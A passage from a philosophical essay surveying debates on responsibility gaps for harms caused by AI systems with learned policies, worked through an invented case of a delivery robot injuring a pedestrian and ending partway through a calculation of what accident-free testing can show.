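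### A gap or an ordinary accident

If the company reasonably does without the extra supervisor and the collision then happens, we would naturally call it an accident. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, takes this view of deaths that occur even though everyone exercised due care, and calls them "the normal gap that we accept in engineering". He would not accept a machine that frequently caused such deaths, but he thinks rare ones are no reason to ban a technology. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, likewise argue that some of these harms are blameless, and that the real problem is building machines with a morally acceptable level of risk.

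Himmelreich tests for a gap by asking whether a human who did the same thing would be responsible. This test can give different answers for two accidents with the same cost-benefit figures. Suppose the robot hits someone because its wheel falls off despite regular checks. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a careful driver who is blameless when a wheel comes off unforeseeably. A courier with a well-maintained bicycle would be blameless too, so this is an ordinary accident. But if the robot cuts behind a van at full speed, there is a gap, because a courier who did the same would be to blame.

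The second case lacks the courier's own share of the blame. His employer might have been careful and blameless as well. So it seems that a justified decision to deploy can leave a gap in blame, but the gap doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Himmelreich hesitates to call gaps a problem in themselves, partly because, by his test, animal behaviour also creates them.

### Benefit and institutional choice

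Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible, responsibility should go primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily used some earlier control in a way that caused the later loss of control, and who expected to benefit personally. The operating company gave up close control of each robot by assigning twelve to one supervisor, and it expected to make money. The developer also seems to qualify, because it replaced hand-written rules with a learned policy in order to sell robots.

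The second condition has an obvious appeal. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, describe a similar "flipside argument" that developers who are rewarded when their neural networks do well should also take responsibility when the networks do badly. According to *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, the law often doesn't make benefit an explicit ground for liability, though some strict liability rules arguably rest partly on it.

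Benefiting from a deployment is a better reason to make someone pay compensation than to blame them. Suppose a charity runs the same robots with the same staffing to carry medicines for free, and one of them breaks a pedestrian's wrist. The charity's managers gain nothing personally, but they are just as much at fault as the lunch company's managers. Gong claims that in theory every responsibility gap involves at least one person who meets both conditions. The charity looks like a counterexample, unless the satisfaction of doing good counts as a personal benefit, in which case the benefit condition excludes hardly anyone.

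Søgaard and Stamatiou also argue that nobody can separate a neural network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, so developers must be responsible for all of them or for none. They think human actions pose the same dilemma, and conclude that machines create no special responsibility gap. But they count an event as foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability. By that definition, nobody can foresee a 1-in-1,000 collision, even though the company in the worked example knows the odds exactly. A deployer can be negligent about a failure rate without being able to predict the individual failures.

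Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that any accountability gap in military AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. He describes an algorithm that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile. An army then uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary. The algorithm works as designed, so Filler blames whoever relied on its certification without considering the new setting. He holds that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal force to it.

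He compares her to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy removes her from command anyway, because she is responsible for building a crew that can act well without her. The comparison is useful in the delivery case because it draws attention to the managers, who decided that one person could watch twelve robots, rather than to the supervisor, who would be easy to blame for looking at the wrong screen.

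But somebody on the captain's ship was negligent, so the example doesn't cover a collision that happens even though everyone took proper care. Filler also accepts that refusing to deploy can be wrong. A commander who chooses a predictable human process over a more precise but less proven machine, when the human process is worse at telling civilians from soldiers, may be accepting deaths she could have prevented. Similarly, a company does not make the pavement safer by keeping its robots in the depot and sending out reckless cyclists instead.

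### Responsibility for the risk and for the injury

Even if the company is responsible for taking a risk, that may seem less than being responsible for a broken wrist, because it took the same risk every day that its robots hit nobody. The difficulty is greater under Da Silva's definition of a gap, which compares amounts of responsibility. If the injury warrants more responsibility than the company bears for taking the risk, part of the gap remains.

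Himmelreich answers with the example of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, yet nobody thinks this reduces his responsibility. People can still hold him responsible for that particular victim's death because he controlled the broader outcome, that one of the two would die. The example shows that a random element need not dilute responsibility, but it is an easy case because the killer wants a death and makes it certain. The company makes an injury only slightly more likely and hopes to avoid it.

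A courier who rides blindly behind a van doesn't control whether anyone is on the other side. Like a company that deploys a learned policy, he controls only the risk, yet people readily blame him if he hits someone and breaks their wrist. So responsibility for a risk is not necessarily a lesser form of responsibility. The courier differs from a careful company because his risk is large and he has no good reason to take it.

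Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reach a similar result by tracing blame back to an earlier choice. Someone who does harm while drunk may lack control at the time, but people can blame him indirectly because he could have prevented the harm while he was still sober. If the operating company knew that its robots sped past blind spots and sent them out anyway, it is in much the same position. But tracing only works if there was an earlier fault, and a company that reasonably did without the $40,000 supervisor committed none.

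Another of Himmelreich's examples fits such a company better. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander may not be to blame, but others can rightly ask her to justify the decision, and she may owe an apology. She has a strong justification, since the climber would have died without the attempt. The operating company would have to justify exposing strangers to injury to deliver lunch to its customers.

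## The case for being answerable without fault

The rescue commander owes others a justification because she knowingly put people in danger. Some philosophers go further and argue that people can owe a moral response to a harm even if they took every reasonable care to avoid it. If so, the developer and the operating company could still owe the pedestrian a response even after proving that they had done nothing wrong.

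### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. A bystander would regret the death, but the driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which is sorrow together with the wish that his own actions had not led to it. Other people will tell him he could not have helped it, yet they would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on.

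Agent-regret is a feeling, and it doesn't follow that the driver owes anyone anything. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that he does. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver meets both conditions, because everyone who drives has to guard against hitting people. He meets them even though he fully carried out this obligation. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from strict liability in law. A driver who can show that he was careful escapes blame but still has to answer for the death.

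To answer, he must acknowledge his part, explain what happened from his side and assure the parents that he took care. He can do this briefly, perhaps by saying only that he did his best and that his efforts failed for reasons beyond his control. Even if the parents already know that he was careful, Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear it from him. An eyewitness could give them the same facts without answering for anything.

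Other philosophers usually tie answerability to judgment. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgment. In hitting the child, the driver was not acting on a reason he could now defend, and he finds nothing in his driving to correct when he looks back. Shoemaker concludes that the driver is not answerable.

### Reasons that persist

Kiener builds his argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when somebody fails to act on a reason, even justifiably, the reason does not "evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who has good reason to take the children to the beach today, but cannot, has a reason to take them tomorrow. If that is impossible too, the parent should make it up to them another way, or at least apologise.

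Applied to the lorry driver, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians.
2. He took every precaution, but the thing that the precautions were meant to prevent happened anyway.
3. The reasons behind his obligation therefore persist, and now favour the next best thing.
4. He would treat the family with disrespect, and so harm them further, if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.
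5. Answering to the parents is how he avoids this, so it is at least part of the next best thing.

The third step is the weakest. Gardner was writing about reasons that people fail to conform to, but the driver did everything that his duty of care required. Kiener acknowledges this and argues that the driver fell short in another sense, because his precautions did not achieve their purpose. This is plausible if the driver's reason all along was to keep the child alive and taking care was only a means to that, but less so if he was morally required only to take care.

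Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do afterwards, and doesn't claim to have proved it. A critic could say that ordinary decency explains the same thing, since a passenger in the cab would also be callous if she shrugged and asked for a lift to the station, though she caused nothing and had no duty to watch the road. But it would make sense for the parents to question the driver about precautions and little sense to question the passenger. Decency alone doesn't explain that difference, which counts in Kiener's favour.

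### Who is answerable for the broken wrist

Kiener applies his two conditions to a self-driving vehicle and finds that many people are answerable, from software engineers to safety consultants. The invented delivery case gives a similar result.

| Party | Contribution to the injury | Obligation to guard against it | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineers | Designed the reward and the simulator | Build a robot that avoids pedestrians | Yes |
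| Developer's testers | Passed the policy as fit for sale | Test unusual situations as well as common ones | Yes |
| Operating company's managers | Chose the street, the hours and the staffing | Run the robots safely | Yes |
| Supervisor | Did not press the stop button | Watch her robots and stop them in time | Yes, if an omission can be a cause |
| City officials | Licensed the robots | Keep safety rules up to date | Yes |
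| Driver of the van | Blocked the pavement and the view | Keep pavements clear for the people using them | Probably |
| Customer | Ordered the lunch | None | No |
| Robot | Hit the pedestrian | None, because it cannot have obligations | No |

The supervisor is the awkward case because she failed to act, and Kiener sets aside the question of how people can be responsible for omissions. He mentions one theory on which causing something means transferring energy to it, which she didn't do, and another on which it means making a difference, which she would have done by pressing the button. Her duty to prevent the collision was clearer than almost anyone's, so it would be strange if whether she had to answer for it depended on which theory of causation is correct.

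Kiener argues that each of these people is answerable even if they contributed only a little. In one example, an engineer, Carol, designs a car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car accelerates in fog, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, since neither caused a separate part of it. At most, a smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing.

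People whose work played no part in the harm are not answerable for it. Suppose the delivery robot had a back-up brake with a hidden defect that would have made it fail, but the main controls never engaged it. The engineer who designed the brake would not be answerable for the broken wrist.

Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and that this leads to a dilemma: so many people are answerable that holding them all to account would be impossible in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

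The dilemma seems less serious than he suggests. Unlike a prison sentence, answering can be shared, and fifty engineers could contribute to one honest report. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes a similar proposal for medicine, in which the people responsible for a diagnostic system share answerability in Kiener's sense. Kiener says it may be appropriate to approach the people with more responsibility first. The pedestrian therefore has a good reason to start with the managers who set the staffing, and it would not be arbitrary if she never reached the junior tester.

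### Volunteers

If someone volunteers to answer for the harm, nobody has to be singled out. In an earlier paper, *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener argued that people can make themselves answerable simply by declaring that they are, much as they can bind themselves by promising. He adapts a theory from the philosopher David Owens, who thinks that promises bind partly because it is good for people to have authority over what others owe them. Kiener argues that injured people have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, and in being able to insist on it or waive it. His account treats the injury as a matter between people and not just as an insurance claim.

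Kiener limits the power to volunteer to people who took part in developing or using the machine, because a stranger who declared himself answerable might insult the pedestrian or distract attention from the people she wants to hear from. Volunteering is most valuable when the volunteer was close to the harm and made an important contribution to it. It is usually optional, but he thinks it can become a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else could do it in a meaningful way.

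In the 2022 paper, Kiener assumed that a responsibility gap exists, which invited the objection that nobody can create responsibility by announcing it. The later account allows Kiener a better reply, which is that the volunteer was already answerable, and by stepping forward she permits others to hold her answerable without treating her unfairly.

*Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025) is also about people taking responsibility for what machines do. This approach is attractive partly because people can take responsibility before they have control. If a manager at the operating company agrees to answer for every collision, she will soon want the test results, the robots' records and the authority to take the robots off the street, and she may have had none of these before.

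Champagne and Tonkens go further, requiring the officer who signs their "blank check" to accept blame and punishment as a condition of holding her post. They compare her to a patient who consents to the risks of an experiment, and to a ship's captain whose job includes taking the blame for her officers' conduct. A commander who is unsure how the machines will behave has a strong reason not to deploy them. They conclude that the army should not use the machines at all if no suitable person will sign.

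Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander was at fault, she is blameworthy whether or not she signed anything. If she wasn't, her signature cannot make her blameworthy, just as nobody becomes worthy of hatred by declaring that they are. Punishing her without blaming her would be no better, because she would risk conviction for a grave crime she could not foresee when she took the job.

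These objections are convincing, but they are much weaker when the volunteer accepts only answerability. An operating company could fairly require its head of operations to meet anyone a robot injures and explain the company's decisions. She would risk an uncomfortable meeting, and she would know this when she took the job.

### Moral entanglement

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a declaration. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The child's parents are not to blame, but they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might, would have misunderstood what it is to be a parent.

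Goetze calls the parents' relation to the incident moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and someone or something else's begins. The parents shaped the child, but the child acted independently. Even the lorry driver is entangled with his own past self, since he cannot help wondering what he might have done differently.

The people who train a machine are in much the same position as the parents. They choose the data and the reward, and they decide when the training has succeeded, so their intentions shape what the machine does even though they did not choose any particular movement. Goetze concludes that they should take on some of the duties of someone at fault, such as apologising, offering compensation, explaining what happened and changing the system. The same connection entitles them to some credit when the machine does good.

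Entanglement creates obligations when it is strong, but only reasons that other considerations may outweigh when it is weak. It is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is why a parent usually owes more for a child's behaviour than a citizen owes for a government's.

Suppose two engineers did the same work on the delivery robot's reward formula, one out of devotion to robotics and the other for the salary. Goetze's account would imply that the devoted engineer owes the pedestrian more. Kiener's account gives a better answer because it depends on what each engineer did and what her job required. Goetze's account does better with an engineer who joined the developer the week after the collision. She contributed nothing to the collision, so she fails Kiener's first condition, but it would still be natural for her to apologise on the developer's behalf.

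### Whether answers are enough

The pedestrian may want somebody to blame, and an explanation may not satisfy her. Kiener replies that blame remains possible. If people's answers reveal that someone ignored a warning or skipped a test, blame is appropriate. If they reveal no fault, he thinks believers in the gap have to explain why anyone would still need blame when there is a fair way of obtaining answers.

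People who believe in the responsibility gap can reply that the pedestrian could have resented a careless courier, whereas with the robot she may get only explanations from a dozen careful people. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that writers in this debate mean different things by responsibility. Kiener (2022) accepts that volunteers can fill a gap in answerability but may leave one in liability to blame or punishment.

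Answers are still valuable in themselves. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats demanding answers as one of the natural ways people hold each other responsible, and such a demand can lead to an apology and a change in behaviour. An opaque learned policy need not prevent this. Kiener distinguishes answering from giving a detailed account of how the harm came about, so an engineer who cannot explain why the network took that path can still explain why she rewarded speed so heavily and what she did to check the result.

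### Whether a volunteer can be a scapegoat

Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal works like scapegoating, since it attaches blame to someone who need not have caused the harm. They argue that informed consent makes it fair, because the commander agrees in advance to answer for the machines rather than being singled out afterwards. If someone forces her to agree, that person is arguably responsible for what the machines do.

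Consent is a weaker safeguard in an ordinary workplace. If the operating company adds a clause to the supervisor's contract saying that she accepts responsibility for all twelve robots, she may sign because she needs the job. Nobody would have forced her, but she is the person a company would choose as a scapegoat. Champagne and Tonkens could reply that she has neither the rank nor the information that they require. Kiener's criteria protect her less well because they include closeness to the harm, which points to her, as well as the importance of a contribution, which points to the managers and engineers. It would be safer to let people volunteer to take responsibility only for decisions that they had the power to change.

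A senior volunteer can cause the opposite problem. If the chief executive apologises on television, the company may treat the matter as closed before anyone has asked the engineers about the missing vans. On Kiener's account the engineers are still answerable, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. But if the pedestrian may still question all of them, the volunteer hasn't reduced the number of people who are answerable.

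### How far causation reaches

Many programmers who contributed to the delivery robot have never heard of it. One of them may have written a free software library for training neural networks that the robot's developer used ten years later. Without her library, the robot would have had a different policy and might have waited behind the van. Kiener says that even a tiny contribution can make someone answerable, so his first condition does not exclude her.

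Kiener's second condition might. A programmer who writes a general mathematical library has to guard against errors in the mathematics, but she probably doesn't have to guard against collisions on pavements. However, Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI shares a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. She has nothing to answer for if her activity is writing mathematical software, but she may owe the pedestrian an explanation if it is developing AI. Kiener doesn't say how broadly to describe an activity, and the number of answerable people depends heavily on that choice.

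Goetze can treat the library's author as weakly entangled, with some reason to respond but no obligation. That seems closer to what most people would expect of her. If the pedestrian wrote to her, a kind reply would be enough, but the engineers who left parked vans out of the simulator would owe a full explanation of why they did.

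## The case that responsibility gaps are harmless or misdescribed

If careful people can still owe the pedestrian an explanation and a payment, it's unclear how much she loses when nobody is to blame. Some philosophers accept that gaps in blame occur but deny that they do much harm. Others think the term "responsibility gap" misdescribes the problem. People who worry about these gaps usually fear that wrongs will go unpunished, that people will have too little reason to take care, or that victims will get no answer.

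### Gaps without carelessness

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, says that a responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous system did, and the system's autonomy is the reason. He describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to find out what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not control or predict its movements, but she is plainly to blame because she took no care. Königs concludes that a gap can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice.

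People who believe in responsibility gaps need an example of conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the harm, but is blameless because the machine is autonomous. Königs thinks they have not given one.

Suppose the developer of the delivery robot tests it on a thousand streets and sells it without reading its program. If a programmer had written a rule that sent the robot behind parked vans at full speed, selling it without reading the program would be careless, because the developer could have found the rule in an afternoon. A learned policy has no such rule to read, so the same conduct might be blameless. This seems to meet the challenge, although the developer is excused because the policy is unreadable, not because the robot is independent.

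Königs's main argument is about deterrence. He distinguishes three things that discourage carelessness: blame, a moral duty to pay damages, and punishment. Critics fear that a responsibility gap would make all three unjust and so remove the reasons to take care. Königs replies that only people who took care would escape them. In his view, a company that gave no thought to blind spots can fairly face all three. He adds that even if a machine's autonomy did make careless people blameless, it might still be just to make them pay damages or to punish them as a deterrent.

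This deals with unpunished wrongs and weak deterrence in principle, but in practice deterrence depends on people getting caught. Königs admits that it is hard to say how much care a new, unpredictable machine requires, so people will sometimes get more or less blame than they deserve. He calls this problem "epistemic rather than metaphysical", meaning that somebody may be responsible even though others cannot tell who it is or how responsible they are.

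The distinction matters less to a developer deciding how much to test. Suppose leaving parked vans out of the tests saves $100,000, and the developer would have to pay $400,000 if a court found it careless after a collision. If courts discover such carelessness in one case in five, the expected penalty is $80,000, so skipping the tests is profitable. The developer is to blame, so this example contains no responsibility gap, but the expected penalty is still too small to deter the developer from skipping the tests.

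Königs also answers Sparrow's claim that killing people when no one is responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. He says that an army can show respect in other ways, such as with monuments or a minute's silence, and that the best way is to avoid killing civilians, which might require autonomous weapons. He argues that seeing the lack of a responsible person as an insult is only a convention, which people could change. He thinks the same reply works for self-driving cars and work robots.

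The reply is convincing about symbols. However, Sparrow also said that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and they can't learn that from a monument. Königs defines responsibility in terms of blame and praise, so his argument doesn't address this demand for answers. Addressing it in the pedestrian's case would require something like Kiener's account, on which even people who were careful have to explain themselves.

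### Responsibility without consequences

Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, claims more radically that nobody is ever responsible for what an AI system does. He argues that whether people deserve praise or blame depends only on factors internal to them, such as what they were aware of and what they freely decided. What a machine does is at best a consequence of those decisions, and he holds that consequences make no difference to blame. He says the resulting gap is inevitable and not new.

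One of his examples resembles the collision behind the van. Suzy pushes open a door and knocks over Billy, who was standing behind it. She caused his injury, but she is not to blame if she could not reasonably have been expected to know he was there. If she was careless, she would presumably deserve blame for her carelessness, and just as much if Billy had not been there.

On this view, a courier who rides blindly behind a van is to blame for riding blindly, but not for the broken wrist. Similarly, a company that ignores reports of speeding robots is to blame from the day it ignores them, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Demirtas therefore denies that the gap prevents just punishment. He also says people can still have duties of reparation when AI causes harm. This is plausible, since the Henleys had to compensate Mirvahedy though they were not at fault.

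To accept the argument, people would have to give up the ordinary belief that a driver who carelessly kills a child is responsible for the death. Even then, they could still blame a careless courier for his bad decision, but when a well-tested robot causes harm, there may be no bad decision to blame anyone for.

### Tragic choices

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are worth having. He focuses on tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other, so any decision leaves one unmet. His main example is the allocation of ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A doctor who saves one patient may always feel that she failed the other, and people may blame her even though she could not have saved both.

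People sometimes cope with such choices by telling themselves that there was no real conflict, by accepting the choice as theirs and living with the guilt, or by getting someone else to choose. In the last case, the other person suffers instead. Danaher mentions Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that everyone else doesn't have to. Delegating to a machine does less harm because a machine feels no distress. But that benefit disappears if people then blame whoever delegated the choice, so Danaher thinks the responsibility gap should stay open in these cases.

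The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating does not reduce anyone's responsibility. He argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget among treatments are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be justified separately from the decision that follows, as when two farmers take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. He also suggests that the managers arguably should not have been held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place.

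The second reply creates a problem for him. If the managers would not have been responsible had they made the choice themselves, the machine leaves no gap by Himmelreich's test. The machine spares them undeserved guilt and blame, which is a real benefit, but not a benefit of a responsibility gap.

Danaher has an answer to each of the three fears, at least for tragic choices:

- **Unpunished wrongs.** There may be no wrong to punish, since every option was bad.
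- **Weak deterrence.** People should openly discuss whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, which makes it harder for a company to use the machine as an excuse.
- **Victims.** If delegation causes serious and unexpected harm, a social insurance fund can compensate them without making any individual liable.

Danaher's view is less helpful to victims who want an explanation. He thinks it's sometimes better for a system to be opaque about how it weighs competing values, because spelling out the trade-off puts the burden of the choice back on people. A family whose father was refused a ventilator might then get money but no explanation.

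None of this excuses the harm caused by the delivery robot, which only had to wait a few seconds behind the van. Danaher would agree, since he limits his argument to tragic choices and to machines that people have good reason to think reliable.

### The search for someone to punish

Danaher was more worried in an earlier paper, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He predicted that as robots cause more harm, people will look for somebody who deserves to suffer for it and find nobody. He called this a retribution gap and argued that it is much harder to close than a gap in liability. An insurer can pay for the broken wrist, but punishing an insurer who did nothing wrong would not give anyone justice.

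Punishing careless people does not fully solve this problem. Königs notes that Danaher thinks negligence alone doesn't deserve retribution, so the operating company might owe damages and still be the wrong target for punishment. Danaher also fears that people who see nobody punished will lose trust in the legal system. His later paper mentions the opposite danger, that they will punish the wrong person. It cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who described how users of automated driving systems can take the blame for a design they had no say in. The supervisor with twelve robots is in a similar position.

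Königs replies that punishing careless people as a deterrent may satisfy some of the public's desire for justice. Beyond that, he doesn't think the law should cater to a desire for retribution, and he finds it odd to wish that more people were blameworthy just so others could blame them. Oimann and Tollon (2025) report in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that Steven Kraaijeveld goes further and argues that people's retributive intuitions can't justify retribution at all.

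These replies may be right about how much weight the desire deserves, but Danaher was also predicting what people would do because of it. An angry public can get the supervisor fired even if its anger is unjustified. Experiments are needed to establish whether people feel this way about machines. If they do, Königs has done less to rule out this harm than any other.

### Whether "harmless gap" makes sense

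Champagne, who proposed the "blank check" with Tonkens, argues in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) that Königs's position is contradictory because responsibility gaps are undesirable by definition. A hurricane far out at sea may bother nobody, but a calamity must bother somebody, because "calamity" already means something bad. In the same way, Champagne argues, responsibility is a good thing and a gap is a lack of it, so anyone who accepts that responsibility gaps exist has accepted that they are a problem.

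Königs anticipated this objection. He says that if gaps are problematic by definition, he will deny that they exist. Champagne would count that as progress, but it changes little, because Königs would still believe that nobody is to blame for certain harms and that this does little damage. To show that the damage is serious, a critic would need evidence about deterrence or victims rather than a definition of "gap".

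Champagne's more substantial objection is to Königs's assumption that careless people remain to blame for what their machines do. Champagne argues that a truly autonomous machine breaks the link between its makers and its actions, so even a morally perfect company would have no control over what the machine did after its release. If nothing connects the harm to what the makers did or intended, Champagne thinks it is a mistake to call them negligent.

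This treats a machine's autonomy as a better excuse than it is. Champagne himself says that people can refrain from releasing such machines, and a company that releases one without thinking has been careless before the machine does anything. Investigators can find evidence of that carelessness in test records and emails, even if they can't explain the machine's choice. The delivery robot's frozen policy also has nothing like the free will Champagne has in mind.

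Demirtas compares using AI to a soldier shooting an arrow into a war zone. If the soldier took all reasonable precautions and the arrow kills someone, he thinks she is not responsible for the death. Champagne calls the comparison question-begging, because an arrow has no choices to make. He prefers the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to fly. He asks whether anyone would give police officers such a gun, and whether it would be fair to hold an officer responsible when a bullet picked its own direction.

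The example seems to help Königs. If an officer knew that the bullets behaved independently and fired them near a crowd, their independence would make her reckless rather than excuse her. She would have a better defence if every test had shown that the bullets flew straight.

### Whether the concept misleads

Veluwenkamp (2025) argues in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split in two. One new concept is the epistemic responsibility gap, a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and the other is control misalignment, a fault in how control is distributed.

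The delivery case could involve both problems. The pedestrian may not be able to find out whether the developer's tests or the company's staffing was careless, and better records would help with that. The supervisor has the job of preventing collisions but can't watch twelve screens at once, while the managers who could reduce the number are not in the control room. Better records would not fix this, but giving her only four robots to supervise might. This supports Da Silva's objection to using one label for several problems.

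The split is less helpful for the case that troubled Matthias. If investigators know every relevant fact, the right people had the right amount of control, and all of them were careful, there is nobody left to identify and no control to reassign. Someone who still feels that the pedestrian lacks something needs a third concept, which would closely resemble the original idea of a responsibility gap.

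Daniel Tigard, whose argument Danaher summarises, would say she lacks nothing. If responsibility traces back to a human, that person can be held responsible. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, it was a mistake to demand a responsible party. This conclusion is hard to accept when the robot has replaced a courier she could have blamed.

Oimann and Tollon trace the dispute over responsibility gaps to an older one. Before 1962, philosophers commonly assumed that we should hold someone responsible because she already is responsible, by virtue of capacities such as free will. Many philosophers read Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, published that year, as reversing this order. On their reading, being responsible depends on practices such as resentment and gratitude, so there are no separate facts about responsibility that these practices must match.

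Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and sorted them mainly by vocabulary. They assumed that writers who rely on terms such as "control" and "autonomy" put being responsible before the practice of holding people responsible. In that group, Sparrow and Heather Roff believe in gaps, but Oimann and Tollon class Himmelreich, Kraaijeveld and Danaher (2016) as sceptics. The other two authors, Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, put the practice first, and both deny that there is a gap.

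The diagnosis explains why Sparrow and Tigard seem to talk past each other. But it can't explain the whole dispute, because Sparrow and Himmelreich agree about which comes first and still disagree about gaps. Danaher's placement is also debatable, since he argued that people would find no fitting target for retribution, and Königs treats that as a special kind of responsibility gap.

Philosophers who think responsibility depends on practices usually require that resentment be fitting, so a majority could not make the careful managers blameworthy just by resenting them. Likewise, young children would not become responsible just because most people started blaming them. Resentment can be understandable without being fitting, like the fear of someone who mistakes a floating stick for a snake. To decide whether resentment of the managers is fitting, these philosophers would probably ask whether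 the managers had ignored the danger to pedestrians. Someone who thinks being responsible comes before being held responsible would ask much the same thing, so the older disagreement may make little difference to this case.

Oimann and Tollon point to studies in which people attribute moral responsibility to robots, and argue that these findings are most awkward for those who side with Tigard. If responsibility comes from people's reactions, they must either take blaming robots seriously or explain why it is not fitting.

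### If blameless harms became common

If machines with learned policies killed several thousand people a year, and investigators regularly found that everyone involved had taken proper care, Königs could no longer object that nobody can say when responsibility gaps occur. He would also have to concede that blame and punishment did little to reduce the deaths, because there would be few careless people to deter.

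His view gives him a reason to doubt that serious harms would stay both common and blameless. Once ten robots have hit people behind vans, sending out another without changing anything is careless. The harms could stay common and blameless only if they kept happening in new ways, or if the machines were so useful that people judged the deaths acceptable, as they largely do with cars.

Demirtas would not have to concede anything about blame, because he thinks nobody was ever responsible for outcomes like these. But duties of reparation would then matter much more, and they could not be based on anyone's fault.

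Danaher could still defend delegating decisions to machines in tragic cases. But if the public kept looking for someone to punish, he would have to admit that what he earlier feared had happened and that insurance funds do not fix it.

If thousands of deaths involved neither a hidden culprit nor misplaced control, Veluwenkamp would have to say that nothing was missing in those cases or return to the old concept of a responsibility gap.

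Tigard's answer would depend largely on how people's practices changed. If people came to resent careful companies and this resentment counted as fitting, he would have to accept that a company can be to blame even after taking every reasonable precaution. If they instead learned to treat the deaths like deaths from bad weather, he would have to say the bereaved were wrong to want someone to blame.

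## How far people can control and foresee a learned policy

Harms from learned policies can remain common without anyone being to blame only if careful people can neither foresee nor prevent them. Whether that condition is met depends on whether people must foresee the particular harm or only that kind of harm.

### Kinds of harm and particular harms

Someone foresees a kind of harm when they know that harms of a certain description are likely, and perhaps how often they will happen. Foreseeing a particular harm requires knowing when, where and to whom it will happen. A developer who foresees only "collisions with pedestrians" learns very little about what to change. Foreseeing "collisions caused by cutting behind parked vans at full speed" would have shown the developer exactly what to change, but nobody had seen the robot do that. The intermediate description, "collisions at blind gaps",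 was easy to foresee and is specific enough to suggest a useful precaution, making the robots slow down wherever they cannot see.

Matthias's argument depends on people being responsible only for the specific events they could have foreseen. If foreseeing the general kind of event were enough, he could not excuse the elevator's manufacturer, since anyone can foresee that an elevator will sometimes keep people waiting.

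Most of Sparrow's opponents require only that people can foresee the kind of harm. A horse's owner, for example, has to know that frightened horses bolt, but not which night it will happen. People who defend responsibility for deployment also need the deployer to have some idea how often the harm will occur. Kiener asks for less, because his careful lorry driver has to answer for a death that he had no reason to expect that day. An employer can be vicariously liable without foreseeing any harm. Better predictions would not answer Sparrow's argument, because it is about who made the choice.

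Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, draws a similar distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which may be partial or indirect. He argues that weak control is enough for responsibility, and that Matthias finds a responsibility gap only because he requires strong control. Khomkhunsorn also sets aside the knowledge condition, arguing that people who deploy a machine in a plainly dangerous setting can foresee the risks.

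This is hasty, because a deployer may foresee the kind of harm and be badly wrong about how often it will happen. He also says that a harm is blameless if the person did not intend it, was neither negligent nor reckless, and faced an accident "entirely beyond" her control. The last condition is too strict, because anyone who deploys a machine could have kept it indoors and so always has some weak control over what it does. Taken literally, the condition would mean that no harm from a deployed machine is ever blameless, which he surely does not intend.

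### What ten million kilometres of testing can show

Suppose a developer drives a policy for 10 million km in tests and it seriously harms nobody. The true rate of harm may still be above zero. If harms occur independently and at a steady average rate of λ per 10 million km, the chance of a clean test is e^(−λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

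e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0.

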